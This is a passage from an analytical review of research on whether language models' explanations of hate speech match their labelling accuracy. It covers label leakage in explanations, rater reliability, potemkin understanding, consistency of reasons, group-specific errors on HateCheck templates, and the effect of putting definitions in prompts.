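Giving a model an explanation to read can improve its labelling. Roy, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection*, tested this on GPT-3.5 and text-davinci, a related OpenAI model, using three datasets, including HateXplain and a collection of implicit hate. Adding explanations raised scores by about 10 to 20% over the baseline on average, and adding the group that a post was about raised them by 20 to 30%.

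The gain is difficult to interpret, because an explanation can reveal the label. In the spoons example, the theft explanation is eight times as likely under "hateful" as under "not hateful". Once a model has read it, the probability of "hateful" rises from 0.30 to

p(hateful | x, e) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77

where 0.24 is the probability that the post is hateful and receives this explanation (0.30 × 0.80). The model now gives the right label. If a person who knew the label wrote the explanation, however, that person did the difficult part of the work.

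The datasets make this kind of leak easy. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) describe the human explanations in HateXplain and the implicit hate collection as explanations of the hateful label. For neutral texts, they had to add a stock sentence saying that the text contained no abuse. If only harmful posts come with an explanation, its presence reveals the label, and giving harmless posts a stock sentence reveals it too. Information about the target may also reveal the label, since many harmless posts attack nobody and would leave that field empty.

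The size of the gain is evidence against a complete leak. A baseline of 0.50 would rise to 0.55 or 0.60, whereas a model that copied the label from the explanation would score close to 1. Either the explanations revealed less than they could have, or the models used them poorly. Attaching explanations of the wrong label to some posts could show which. If scores then fell below the baseline, the models would be following the explanation over the post.

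Until someone separates these possibilities, Roy and colleagues' result is weak evidence that explanations help a model judge posts. In real moderation, nobody has a correct explanation before the decision, so the model would have to write its own.

### Good ratings without a supplied label

The asymmetry between the two tasks cannot fully explain the gap, because models' explanations have also received good ratings when the models were not given the label. In an early study with often encouraging results, *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) gave ChatGPT 795 tweets from Latent Hatred. They asked it to say whether each tweet was implicitly hateful, yes or no, and to give a one-sentence reason, so it chose a label before justifying it.

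ChatGPT classified 636 of the 795 tweets (80%) as hateful, based on the majority of three answers per tweet. All the tweets had the label "implicit hate", so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The test therefore measured only recall, not how many harmless tweets ChatGPT would have flagged.

Crowdworkers rated ChatGPT's explanations and the human-written ones for 100 of the tweets on scales from 1 to 7. ChatGPT's explanations scored higher for clarity (5.39 against 4.68), but the two sets did not differ significantly in informativeness. The human texts were an undemanding standard because they were brief statements such as "non-white people are enemies", while ChatGPT wrote full sentences that connected the implication to the tweet.

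Crowdworkers' ratings of this kind may also be unreliable. For a later study, *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to rate explanations on the same two scales, and their agreement score was only 0.139. The researchers discarded those ratings and trained graduate students instead, who reached 0.721. In the earlier ChatGPT study, research assistants did at least review the crowdworkers' ratings and settle disputed cases.

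Huang and colleagues asked new crowdworkers about each of the 159 tweets that ChatGPT had not called hateful, and counted "hateful" as +1, "not hateful" as −1 and "not sure" as 0. The answers give some idea of whether ChatGPT or the dataset was right when they disagreed.

| What the crowdworkers saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| The tweet alone | −0.41 |
| The tweet and ChatGPT's explanation | −0.52 |
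| The tweet and the human-written explanation | +0.29 |

Readers who saw only the tweet agreed with ChatGPT, and its explanation strengthened their view. Readers who saw the human-written explanation agreed, on average, with the dataset. That explanation may simply have persuaded them, as GPT-3's explanations had persuaded other readers, but it may also have given them information they lacked. The tweets came from hate groups' accounts, which readers could not know from the text alone. Some of ChatGPT's apparent misses are therefore better described as reasonable readings of an isolated tweet.

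Specialists were less impressed by other models. Di Bonaventura and colleagues had four open models label texts and explain the labels, without giving them the correct label. Fifteen AI researchers first rated how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explains its labels. They then spent up to an hour comparing the models' explanations with human reference explanations, which in effect told them the correct label. Afterwards, their ratings were 48% lower for usefulness and 64% lower for trustworthiness. They complained most often about logical errors, such as contradictions, followed by vagueness.

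One of the four models was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the same base model that earned high marks in DetoxLLM. Several things besides the supplied label could explain the difference. DetoxLLM's version had been trained on ChatGPT's explanations, and its raters had no reference text to compare its output with. The fifteen researchers were also strict raters, who rejected 39% of the human reference explanations as well. The drop in their ratings is measured against what they had expected, so it partly reflects how high their expectations were.

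### Wrong labels and the explanations that come with them

The most useful ratings of explanations written without a supplied label come from *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for detecting hate speech in English, French and Greek. A language model judges each text with help from a dictionary of slurs and their meanings, and explains its decision if it flags the text. Eighteen people who work with organisations concerned with online safety labelled 1,600 texts for the evaluation. They then rated the explanations from 1 to 5, so they had already formed their own view of the texts before rating.

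The researchers ran the system with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and with smaller models based on Llama. In the table, "content" measures how well the explanation reflects why the text is hate speech.

| | Precision | Recall | Content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 0.92 | 0.89 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| English, Llama-based | 0.82 | 0.82 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| French, Claude | 0.96 | 0.91 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
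| French, Llama-based | 0.92 | 0.73 | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Greek, Claude | 0.75 | 0.92 | 3.35 | 4.12 |
| Greek, Llama-based | 0.82 | 0.86 | 3.19 | 4.04 |

Content ratings were high in English and French, where most flags were correct. They were about a point lower in Greek, where about a quarter of Claude's flags were false alarms. Liartis and colleagues attribute much of the variation to misclassified texts. Explanations of wrong flags were rated lower for content but were still acceptably fluent. They often contained irrelevant details, and some explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was.

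The numerical example predicts this pattern. When the model has to choose the label and chooses wrongly, it usually explains the wrong thing, and a reader who knows the right label rates the explanation lower. The high averages in English and French are consistent with this argument because the model had usually found the right label by itself in those languages.

The question itself partly produces this pattern, though, because a rater who thinks a text is not hate speech can hardly say that an explanation captures well why it is. Liartis and colleagues also give no separate averages for correct flags and false alarms, so how much false alarms lower the marks is unknown. False alarms cannot explain all the differences in the table either, since the Llama-based model had fewer of them than Claude in Greek and still received slightly lower content marks.

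The French results show another way explanation ratings can hide labelling errors. The Llama-based model missed 27% of the hateful texts and Claude missed only 9%, yet their content ratings differ by just 0.05. The system writes an explanation only when it flags a text, so missed texts get no rating, and a model can miss many hateful texts and still have an excellent average for its explanations.

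### Labels and explanations of the same memes

A direct comparison needs labels and explanations from the same model on the same material. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (Xing, Chai and colleagues, 2026) provides one with M3, a benchmark of 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and the Chinese platform Weibo. Models received no training on the task. They had to label each meme as hateful or normal, assign hateful memes to categories, and state in a short phrase why a meme was hateful, for example "insult Black people". Asking why a meme is hateful gives away the label, so the benchmark compares labelling without help to explaining a label the model already has.

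These are results for six of the models when they saw only the meme, without the post around it. All scores are out of 100.

| | Label accuracy | Explanation, ROUGE | Explanation, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.3 | 7.2 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.8 | 9.2 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 8.0 | 97.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 76.7 | 8.7 | 97.8 |
| Gemini-3 | 67.0 | 11.6 | 97.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 53.7 | 4.3 | 97.4 |

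On this benchmark, how well a model explained memes was a poor predictor of how well it labelled them. Gemini-3's explanations shared the most words with the reference phrases, but it found only 42% of the hateful memes and labelled worse than every model outside the LLaVA family. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best labeller, had the second-lowest overlap score of the six models.

The way the researchers built M3 weakens this contrast. Three models proposed labels, and the researchers accepted a label automatically when the models largely agreed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was one of the three, so its accuracy partly measures agreement with its own proposed labels. Gemini-3 did not have this advantage. GPT-4o drafted the reference phrases, which people then edited, but drafting them does not seem to have helped GPT-4o much.

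The explanation scores are also crude. A ROUGE score of 11.6 is low in absolute terms, and it depends heavily on the choice of verb because the references are only a few words long. BERTScore barely separates the models. LLaVA-1.6-7B labeled every meme hateful and still scored slightly higher on BERTScore than Gemini-3.

Adding the text of the surrounding post improved Gemini-3's explanations but made it worse at choosing the category of hate. Its ROUGE score rose from 11.6 to 13.1, while its macro-F1 on the eight categories fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Its accuracy on the hateful-or-normal question rose to 73.4. GLM-4.1V also explained slightly better and categorized worse. Xing and colleagues suggest that the post supplies material for an explanation but also makes the category more ambiguous.

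### Right labels for bad reasons, and the reverse

Averages like these cannot show whether a model explains a post correctly but labels that same post wrongly. That requires reading individual answers, which Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond Accuracy* for four older models on 500 images from Hateful Memes, half of them hateful. Each model labeled the image and then briefly justified its label, without being given the correct one. Without examples in the prompt, F1 for the hateful category ranged from 0.45 to 0.59.

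Some correct labels came with bad reasons. GPT-4o mini rightly called a racist meme about Black children hateful, but its justification treated a harmless, widely used meme format as the insult and ignored the caption's reference to a shooting range. LLaVA-7B rightly flagged a meme that attacked feminists, but supported its decision with a quotation that did not appear in the image. These failures are the opposite of what the strict claim describes, because the label is better than the explanation.

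Other answers gave fluent reasons for wrong labels. LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku flagged a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish" and described it as derogatory or stereotyping, although nothing in it was either. Several models called a cruel joke about a child with cancer harmless humour. In these cases both the label and the explanation were wrong, as expected when a model has to justify its own choice.

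The table sets out what each study can contribute to the strict claim.

| | Did the model know the label? | What did the raters know? | Evidence on the strict claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, right or wrong | The verdict in the explanation | None, as GPT-3 chose no labels |
| Khondaker and colleagues | Yes | That all texts were toxic | None, as the test had no labelling task |
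| Nghiem and colleagues | Yes | The explanations argued for the correct label | Indirect, as the labelling scores come from other posts |
| Huang and colleagues | No, but all tweets were hateful | The tweet and one explanation | Individual answers |
| Di Bonaventura and colleagues | No | The human explanation | None, as ratings are not split by label |
| Liartis and colleagues | No | Their own earlier labels | Some evidence against it, for false alarms |
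| Xing and colleagues | Yes, from the question | No human raters | Averages only |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | No | The dataset's label | Individual answers |

Two individual answers come close to what the strict claim describes. One hateful meme puts the words "family trip in Mexico" on a distressing picture of a migrant family. Qwen2-7B's justification identified a border patrol agent and a group of people who were probably immigrants, and described the caption as humorous or ironic. It did not connect these details to the mockery of the family, and concluded that the meme contained nothing offensive.

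ChatGPT did something similar with a tweet about Identity Evropa, an American white nationalist group. The user who posted it asked whether "identitarianism" had a better future than the "alt right" label. When asked three times whether the tweet was hateful, ChatGPT answered "unclear", "yes" and "no", each time with a fluent reason. In one sentence of the "unclear" answer, it said that the group was known for promoting white supremacist and racist views and that the tweet contained no hateful content.

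Both of these answers contain the facts a correct explanation would use, but neither says that those facts make the post hateful, so whether they count as correct explanations depends on how much a grader requires. Huang et al. and Chowdhury et al. present them as illustrations and do not count how often such answers occur.

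## Stating what counts as harmful and applying it to a case

Stating a rule and applying it may be separate skills in a language model, so a model could define hate speech correctly and still fail to recognise it. This is one possible reason for answers like ChatGPT's about the Identity Evropa tweet.

But defining hate speech is different from explaining a hateful post. A model can recite "abuse aimed at people for belonging to a protected group" without reading any post. To explain the spoons post, it has to identify the suggestion of theft and connect it to the neighbours' nationality, which means applying the definition. Evidence that models define concepts better than they use them can therefore show why a model sounds knowledgeable about hate speech and labels it badly. It bears less directly on the strict claim, which is about individual posts.

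### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use the concepts they define. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When completing a poem in that scheme, it paired "out" with "soft". When asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly answered no.

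The formal account begins with tests for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to every relevant text it treats as valid and 0 to every other relevant text. These texts include possible definitions and examples of the concept. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people misunderstand concepts in only a few, orderly ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

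This is why a short exam can test a person's understanding. Let F be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who gets all of S right understands the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with the correct one, f*, on all of S but differs from it somewhere else. S is certain to work as an exam for models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

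Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystone test of understanding. They chose 32 concepts, none of them about harmful content: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct.

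The models then had to use each concept by classifying examples as genuine or not, writing examples that met extra conditions, and editing examples so that they would or would not fit the concept. The failure rates count only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
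| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns of figures differ for classification because the researchers doubled that error rate, so that 1 represents guessing. A figure of 0.55 therefore means that models misclassified 27% of the examples, not more than half. That is still a high error rate for a model that has just defined the concept correctly.

Only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, so requiring a correct definition excluded very few cases. The failure rates are therefore close to plain error rates and do not show whether a model that defines a concept correctly is more likely to use it correctly.

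Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models misunderstood concepts consistently or contradicted themselves. They asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed it the text in a separate request and asked whether the concept applied. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 in about 30%, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so in fewer than 2%. The reasoning models did no better than the others in another automatic test, in which models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. In that test, a model may also disagree with its own answer because of a calculation error rather than a misunderstanding of the concept.

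The framework does not fit hate speech well because it assumes a single correct interpretation, f*. HateCheck comes close to having one, since it defines hate speech explicitly and its annotators agreed almost unanimously. HateXplain's annotators often disagreed, so there may be no single f* for that dataset.

### Objections and later tests

One of two objections that Mancoridis and colleagues discuss is that a correct definition alone is too little evidence of understanding. A teacher, for example, would also want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times. When they required some correct classifications as well, models were only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly. But this is a demanding standard, because a model that is right 90% of the time would answer all ten correctly in only about a third of attempts.

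The other objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not test a group of people. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticises this omission and the assumption that people who can define a concept can also apply it. It argues that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, a correct definition does not prove understanding even in people, and a model that gives one and then fails to apply it is failing as people do. The post still accepts the results as some evidence of a weakness and guesses that people would make fewer mistakes.

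The post also accuses the researchers of inflating their figures by doubling them, and it halves the rates for all three tasks. Only the classification rate had been doubled, so the other two should not have been halved.

The psychological biases are the part of the test most like hate speech detection. Psychologists read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the label for each post was the majority view of three psychologists on whether the writer showed a particular bias. These posts accounted for 560 of the 2,030 classifications, and some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous post.

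Later work avoids some of these problems. *PotARCin* (2026) uses ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers from a few examples how to transform one coloured grid into another. Five models had to write each puzzle's rule as a computer program. If the program solved all the puzzle's examples, the researchers ran it on the grids in the model's other answers. The program made clear exactly what the stated rule implied, yet the models still frequently contradicted their own rules when they classified grids or made new ones. However, these rules were new to the models, whereas the concept of hate speech appears often in their training data.

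*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a failure closer to the strict claim. Models had to detect definitions that the researchers had falsified, for example by deleting an essential phrase. Sometimes the potential problem appeared in a model's written reasoning, but the model still accepted the definition. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one non-reasoning model had rejected.

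*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), a medical study, found a much larger gap. Models averaged 0.918 on questions testing the relevant clinical knowledge, but only 0.25 on tasks that required applying it. The study attributes the gap to a structural limitation of current models. The scores alone can't establish that, since the tasks may be harder for reasons other than the need to apply knowledge.

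*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues generally against such conclusions. It describes a language model as many mechanisms, some reliable and some crude, that work in parallel and together produce one output. The mechanisms that produce a good definition need not be the ones that produce a label. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit, but when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

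On this view, a model can define harmful content correctly and still label a post wrongly for several possible reasons. In the spoons example, the model may have no mechanism that links the joke to the stereotype. It may have such a mechanism, but the post may not activate it, or the mechanism may work from a misreading of the post. The mechanism may also work correctly but be overridden by a cruder one, such as a tendency to treat posts without slurs as harmless. Finally, a model that must answer immediately may have too little computation to use what it knows.

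These causes call for different remedies. A model that lacks the mechanism needs more basic training, but if the mechanism is there and being overridden, strengthening it may be enough. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment on balancing brackets in which amplifying the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, so the model already had the knowledge. Their examples come from arithmetic, logic and similar tasks, mostly in small models. They show that a label can go wrong in this way, but not that hate speech labels do.

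### Whether a single reason is enough

*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studies harmful content itself and tests whether models are consistent with their own reasons. Its method, ArC, compares a model's verdict on a text, its reasons and its later answers about those reasons with one another. It does not check whether the verdict matches the text's dataset label.

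The method has three stages, each in a separate request with no memory of the others:

1. **Justify.** The model says whether a text is toxic and lists its reasons, which the prompt requires to be "non-redundant and jointly sufficient".
2. **Uphold the reasons.** The model sees the text and its full list, and says whether the verdict needs any further reason. One version of the prompt asks about reasons found in the text and another about outside information.
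3. **Uphold the stance.** If the verdict was "toxic", the model sees one of its reasons at a time and says whether a further reason is required. If the verdict was "not toxic", it sees the list with one reason removed.

The ideal model answers "no" when it is given a single reason for toxicity, because Mothilal and colleagues hold that each such reason should be enough alone. For a harmless text, it answers "yes" when one reason is missing, because ruling out insults, for instance, does not rule out threats.

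The sufficiency score for a single reason is

RS = w × C × (1 − I).

The weight w is 1 if the model answers that the reason is sufficient, 0.5 if the answer is doubtful and 0.1 if the model finds the reason insufficient. C is the model's confidence in that answer, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the words. I measures how confident the model is in any additional reasons and how much they differ from the original ones. Suppose a model answers "sufficient" with a confidence of 0.7 but adds new reasons with an I of 0.4. It scores 1 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.42. If it answered "insufficient" with the same C and I, it would score 0.042.

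Mothilal and colleagues ran the test on three Llama models and Mistral's small Ministral-8B model. They took 1,024 texts from each of five datasets, including HateXplain and CivilComments. Most of the texts were toxic. In the table, "strength of support" combines a model's confidence in its initial reasons with the similarity of those reasons to the text. Ranges cover the five datasets, and the sufficiency scores are averages.

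| | Strength of support | Sufficiency score | Single reasons judged sufficient | Irrelevant answers about single reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.04 | 1 to 3% | 60 to 75% |
| Llama-8B | 0.56 to 0.58 | 0.36 | 73 to 81% | 0 to 1% |
| Llama-70B | 0.69 to 0.72 | 0.10 | 8 to 30% | 0% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.04 | 0% | 51 to 61% |

Mothilal and colleagues conclude that the models write highly plausible explanations but reason poorly about how individual reasons support a verdict. They base the claim about plausibility on the strength scores rather than on ratings by people, so a reason that a model generates confidently and that resembles the text might still not convince readers.

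The low sufficiency scores also have different causes in different models. Llama-3B and Ministral-8B mostly failed to answer the question, for instance by repeating that the text was toxic. This failure to follow instructions is common in small models and reveals little about how well they understand toxicity. Llama-8B usually gave the desired answer but lost points because it then added more reasons.

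Llama-70B is interesting because its answers were always relevant. It rated its full list of reasons as sufficient for 89 to 98% of texts, depending on dataset and prompt, but rated a single reason as sufficient for at most 30%. These answers contradict each other only if every reason for toxicity must be sufficient by itself.

Mothilal and colleagues defend that assumption as cautious. They argue that if a text needed several faults to count as toxic, one that only swore at someone would pass as harmless. This argument is convincing when each reason describes something harmful on its own. One text in the study denied that Muslims have a right to religious freedom. Llama-8B gave that denial as a reason, but then said another reason was needed and cited the text's comparison with Satanists and Nazis. Most readers would have found the first reason sufficient, so in this case the model did fail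 to treat its own reason as enough.

Other reasons are sufficient only in combination. A model might say that the spoons post mentions nothing about the neighbours except their nationality, and that it hints that someone will steal. Neither reason alone makes the post hateful, because mentioning a nationality is harmless and a joke about a thieving neighbour need not insult any group. The post is hateful because it links the nationality to theft. HateCheck's definition likewise requires both abuse and a protected target, so a model that treated either as sufficient would be applying the definition wrongly.

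The first prompt adds to this problem by asking for reasons that are jointly sufficient and not redundant. A model that follows this instruction may well split its case into parts that are sufficient only together. When Llama-70B later answers that one part is not enough, that answer may be consistent with the reasons it gave. Someone would have to read the reasons and separate complete harms from partial ones before counting its answers as failures.

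Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the scores against an outside standard. They did check that the scores change when explanations are deliberately corrupted. Swapping reasons between texts, for example, lowered strength of support by 17%, but part of that drop came from also halving the confidence of the swapped reasons. The lack of validation matters for the score on harmless texts, where Ministral-8B did best, with an average of 0.30 across the datasets, mainly because its outputs requested more reasons whatever the verdict.

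ArC is therefore weak evidence that models misapply their own idea of toxicity. It does show that a model can list reasons fluently and still fail to give sensible answers about them, at least among 2024 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

### The same sentence about seven groups

Changing only the group a sentence mentions is a cleaner test of whether a model applies a rule. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) does this with 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, 325 of them hateful. Each template has seven versions with the same correct label, one each about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

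In tests run in September 2026, four models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) each reached a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the whole of HateCheck. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful cases labelled correctly and the share of harmless cases labelled correctly.

To find uneven treatment behind these high scores, Wang and Song calculated an excess error for each group. For each hateful template, they took 1 if the model mislabelled the version about that group and 0 if it did not, then subtracted the average of the same values for the other six groups. If a model mislabels the version about women and one of the other six, the result for women on that template is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They then averaged each group's results across the templates.

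Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek, 1.6 for GLM and a negligible 0.6 for MiniMax. Hy4 missed 32 of the hateful statements about women, around one in ten. Röttger and colleagues found a similar weakness in BERT-based classifiers when they introduced HateCheck.

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, a far higher rate than for any other group. This difference was misleading because most of those errors involved slurs that members of the group use among themselves, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. In the comparison on identical templates, the excess was 3.6 points.

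Each answer contained a label, a confidence score and a brief reason, in that order. Wang and Song compared the reasons for missed statements about women with the reasons for correctly labelled versions of the same templates. They used fixed word patterns to search the reasons for phrases that deny an attack on a group or treat it as personal, and for phrases that refer to a protected group.

Hy4 missed attacks on women in 30 templates that it labelled correctly for other groups. In 22 of these, its reason for the version about women denied the attack or treated it as personal, while its reason for at least one other group cited that group's protected status. The same contrast appeared in 9 of 16 templates for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM. At most 7% of the reasons for correctly labelled versions contained such denials.

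A typical pair is "I have so much disdain for these women" and its counterpart about trans people. In its reasons, DeepSeek called the first "personal disdain" without a protected target and described the second as disdain for a protected group. Since the label came before the reason, the stated criterion may not have determined the label.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. This should have helped if the models had only lacked the rule. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence intervals include both no improvement and an improvement of about four points, so the definition may have helped, but it clearly didn't close the gap. DeepSeek still missed nine statements about women, and in eight of them it denied the attack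 or treated it as personal when giving its reason.

For immigrants, the definition clearly made labeling worse. It mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. Hy4's excess error for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and the model missed 13 statements it had previously caught. Its stated reason for missing them was that the definition does not list immigrants.

### A misapplied rule or a different rule

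Hy4 can evidently follow a definition, since it did so for immigrants. It may make errors about women because it has the same rule for all groups but fails to apply it to women, or because it applies a different rule to women, under which hostility counts as a personal matter unless it is extreme.

Several findings suggest that Hy4 was applying a different rule rather than slipping at random. Its errors concentrate on one group, whereas random slips would affect all groups alike, and its stated reasons share a theme. It also tended to make the same mistake on a statement and on a version with altered spelling. The correlation between its errors on such pairs was 0.55, where 0 would mean no relationship. In the terms of Mancoridis and colleagues, this looks like a stable interpretation that differs from the correct one. A person could hold it too, so it isn't strange in the way a potemkin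 is supposed to be.

Part of the difference may come from a reasonable reading of the examples. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to the characteristic. A threat to murder "that woman" therefore does not obviously attack her for being a woman, while the template's version about a trans person more readily suggests such a motive. But this does not justify all the errors, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

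The models also don't consistently treat abuse of an individual as "not hateful". All four labelled some purely personal abuse as hateful, including "You are human garbage" and "She should be killed", although HateCheck counts neither as hate speech. GLM called this wish for one woman's death hateful, yet excused a threat to murder "that woman" as an exaggerated remark about an individual. The models probably have a stable tendency to take hostility to women less seriously, which they justify with whatever criterion fits the label.

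These results count against the strict claim for most of the missed statements, because an explanation that treats contempt for women as a private grievance is as wrong as the label. But the models gave the label and the reason in one answer, so the two were unlikely to disagree. A fairer test would be to ask the models separately whom the sentence attacks, without mentioning hate.

Some of the reasons are better than their classification suggests. Hy4 withheld the label from "I really can't stand women like you" only because the sentence contained no dehumanisation or call for violence. Its reason identified both the hostility and the protected characteristic, describing dislike of an individual "based on gender", but the pattern search counts it as personalising the attack.

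## Disagreement between the model's definition of harm and the dataset's

When Hy4 excused hostility to women, HateCheck's rule was plainly better than whatever rule Hy4 applied. In other cases, the model and the dataset use different rules and neither is mistaken. A trained classifier learns its dataset's conventions from thousands of labels, while a zero-shot model gets at most a one-paragraph definition. The zero-shot model can therefore understand a post, apply a sensible standard and still disagree with the label.

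### One post under two rules

*DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024), a study of whether classifiers follow their datasets' definitions, gives "white men are trash" as a post whose label depends on the definition of hate speech. The post counts as hateful only if the definition allows hate speech to target a historically dominant group.

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the Dynamic dataset, defines hate as abuse aimed at group characteristics but excludes abuse of men, white people and heterosexuals. The definition used for MHS has no such exception and covers hostile or malicious language that is driven by prejudice and directed at people because of innate characteristics.

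Paschalides and colleagues restated both definitions as short questions joined by a fixed rule:

Dynamic: hateful = intent AND (support OR (scope AND hostile conduct))

MHS: hateful = targeting AND abuse

In the rule for Dynamic, "intent" means that the writer expresses the hostility rather than just reporting or rejecting it, "support" means praise for a hateful person, group or event, and "scope" means that the target belongs to a vulnerable or marginalised group. "White men are trash" meets the conditions for intent and hostile conduct but not for support or scope, so it is not hateful under this rule. It is hateful under the MHS rule because it is abusive and targets people for their race and sex.

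The two rules can also differ in the other direction. A post that praises a hate group without mentioning its victims is hateful under Dynamic's support clause but may not be under the MHS rule, because it is not directed at anyone.

A model might label "white men are trash" as hateful and explain that it insults people for their race and sex. That label is correct on MHS but incorrect on Dynamic. The error on Dynamic could be wrongly counted as evidence for the strict claim, even though the model's explanation and label agree.

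Platforms differ just as much. *Alignment Inertia* (2026), a study of how far a model's training keeps it from following policies given in the prompt, includes two sets of instructions for a moderator. Under the permissive policy, the moderator removes only posts that explicitly dehumanise people over a protected characteristic. Under the restrictive one, the moderator removes anything derogatory or disrespectful towards any person or group, and is told, "When in doubt, remove." The spoons post would come down under the restrictive policy but not under the permissive one, because a hint about theft does not explicitly dehumanise anyone.

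### Putting the definition in the prompt

If the model lacks the dataset's rule, the obvious remedy is to put the rule in the prompt. The largest reported benefit comes from an early study, *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023), which used 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and the forum 4chan. Half of the comments were toxic according to the median of five raters. The prompt defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion, and the model had to rate each comment from 1 to 10 with an explanation.

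With this prompt, GPT-3.5 reached an accuracy of 0.73, compared with at most 0.66 for the Perspective API. The language models had a smaller advantage in ranking comments, with AUCs between 0.77 and 0.81 against 0.76 for Perspective.

Kumar and colleagues then removed the definition and tested GPT-3.5 on 1,000 comments, again half of them toxic. Recall fell from 0.84 to 0.12, or from about 420 of the 500 toxic comments to about 60. Precision rose from 0.69 to 0.85, as false alarms fell from about 190 to about 10. Without a definition, GPT-3.5 apparently gave high ratings only to comments much worse than the raters had in mind. If the cut-off on the ten-point scale stayed the same, a lower one might have recovered some of the lost recall.

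Later tests found much smaller and less consistent effects. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions from research, platform policies, official documents and chatbots into 14 elements. Its basic definition has four: a form of communication, a target, malevolent content, and a motive based on characteristics that the targeted group shares. The paper then adds other elements in various combinations, such as a list of protected characteristics, the consequences of hate speech, exceptions, or a statement that hate can be implicit.

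They tested three small open models on about 3,900 texts from each of three datasets. The table gives macro-F1.

| | No definition | The dataset's own definition | Best of 16 constructed definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, Llama-3-8B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| HateCheck, Mistral-7B | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| HateCheck, Flan-T5-XL | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Dynamic, Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
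| Dynamic, Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Dynamic, Flan-T5-XL | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| MHS, Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| MHS, Mistral-7B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| MHS, Flan-T5-XL | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The dataset's own definition lowered the score in five of the nine cases, even though it should have matched the labels best. The scores in the right-hand column are somewhat inflated because they are the best of 16 attempts on the same test texts. Llama's high score on HateCheck without a definition may also be misleading, since Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama had seen the test cases in training.

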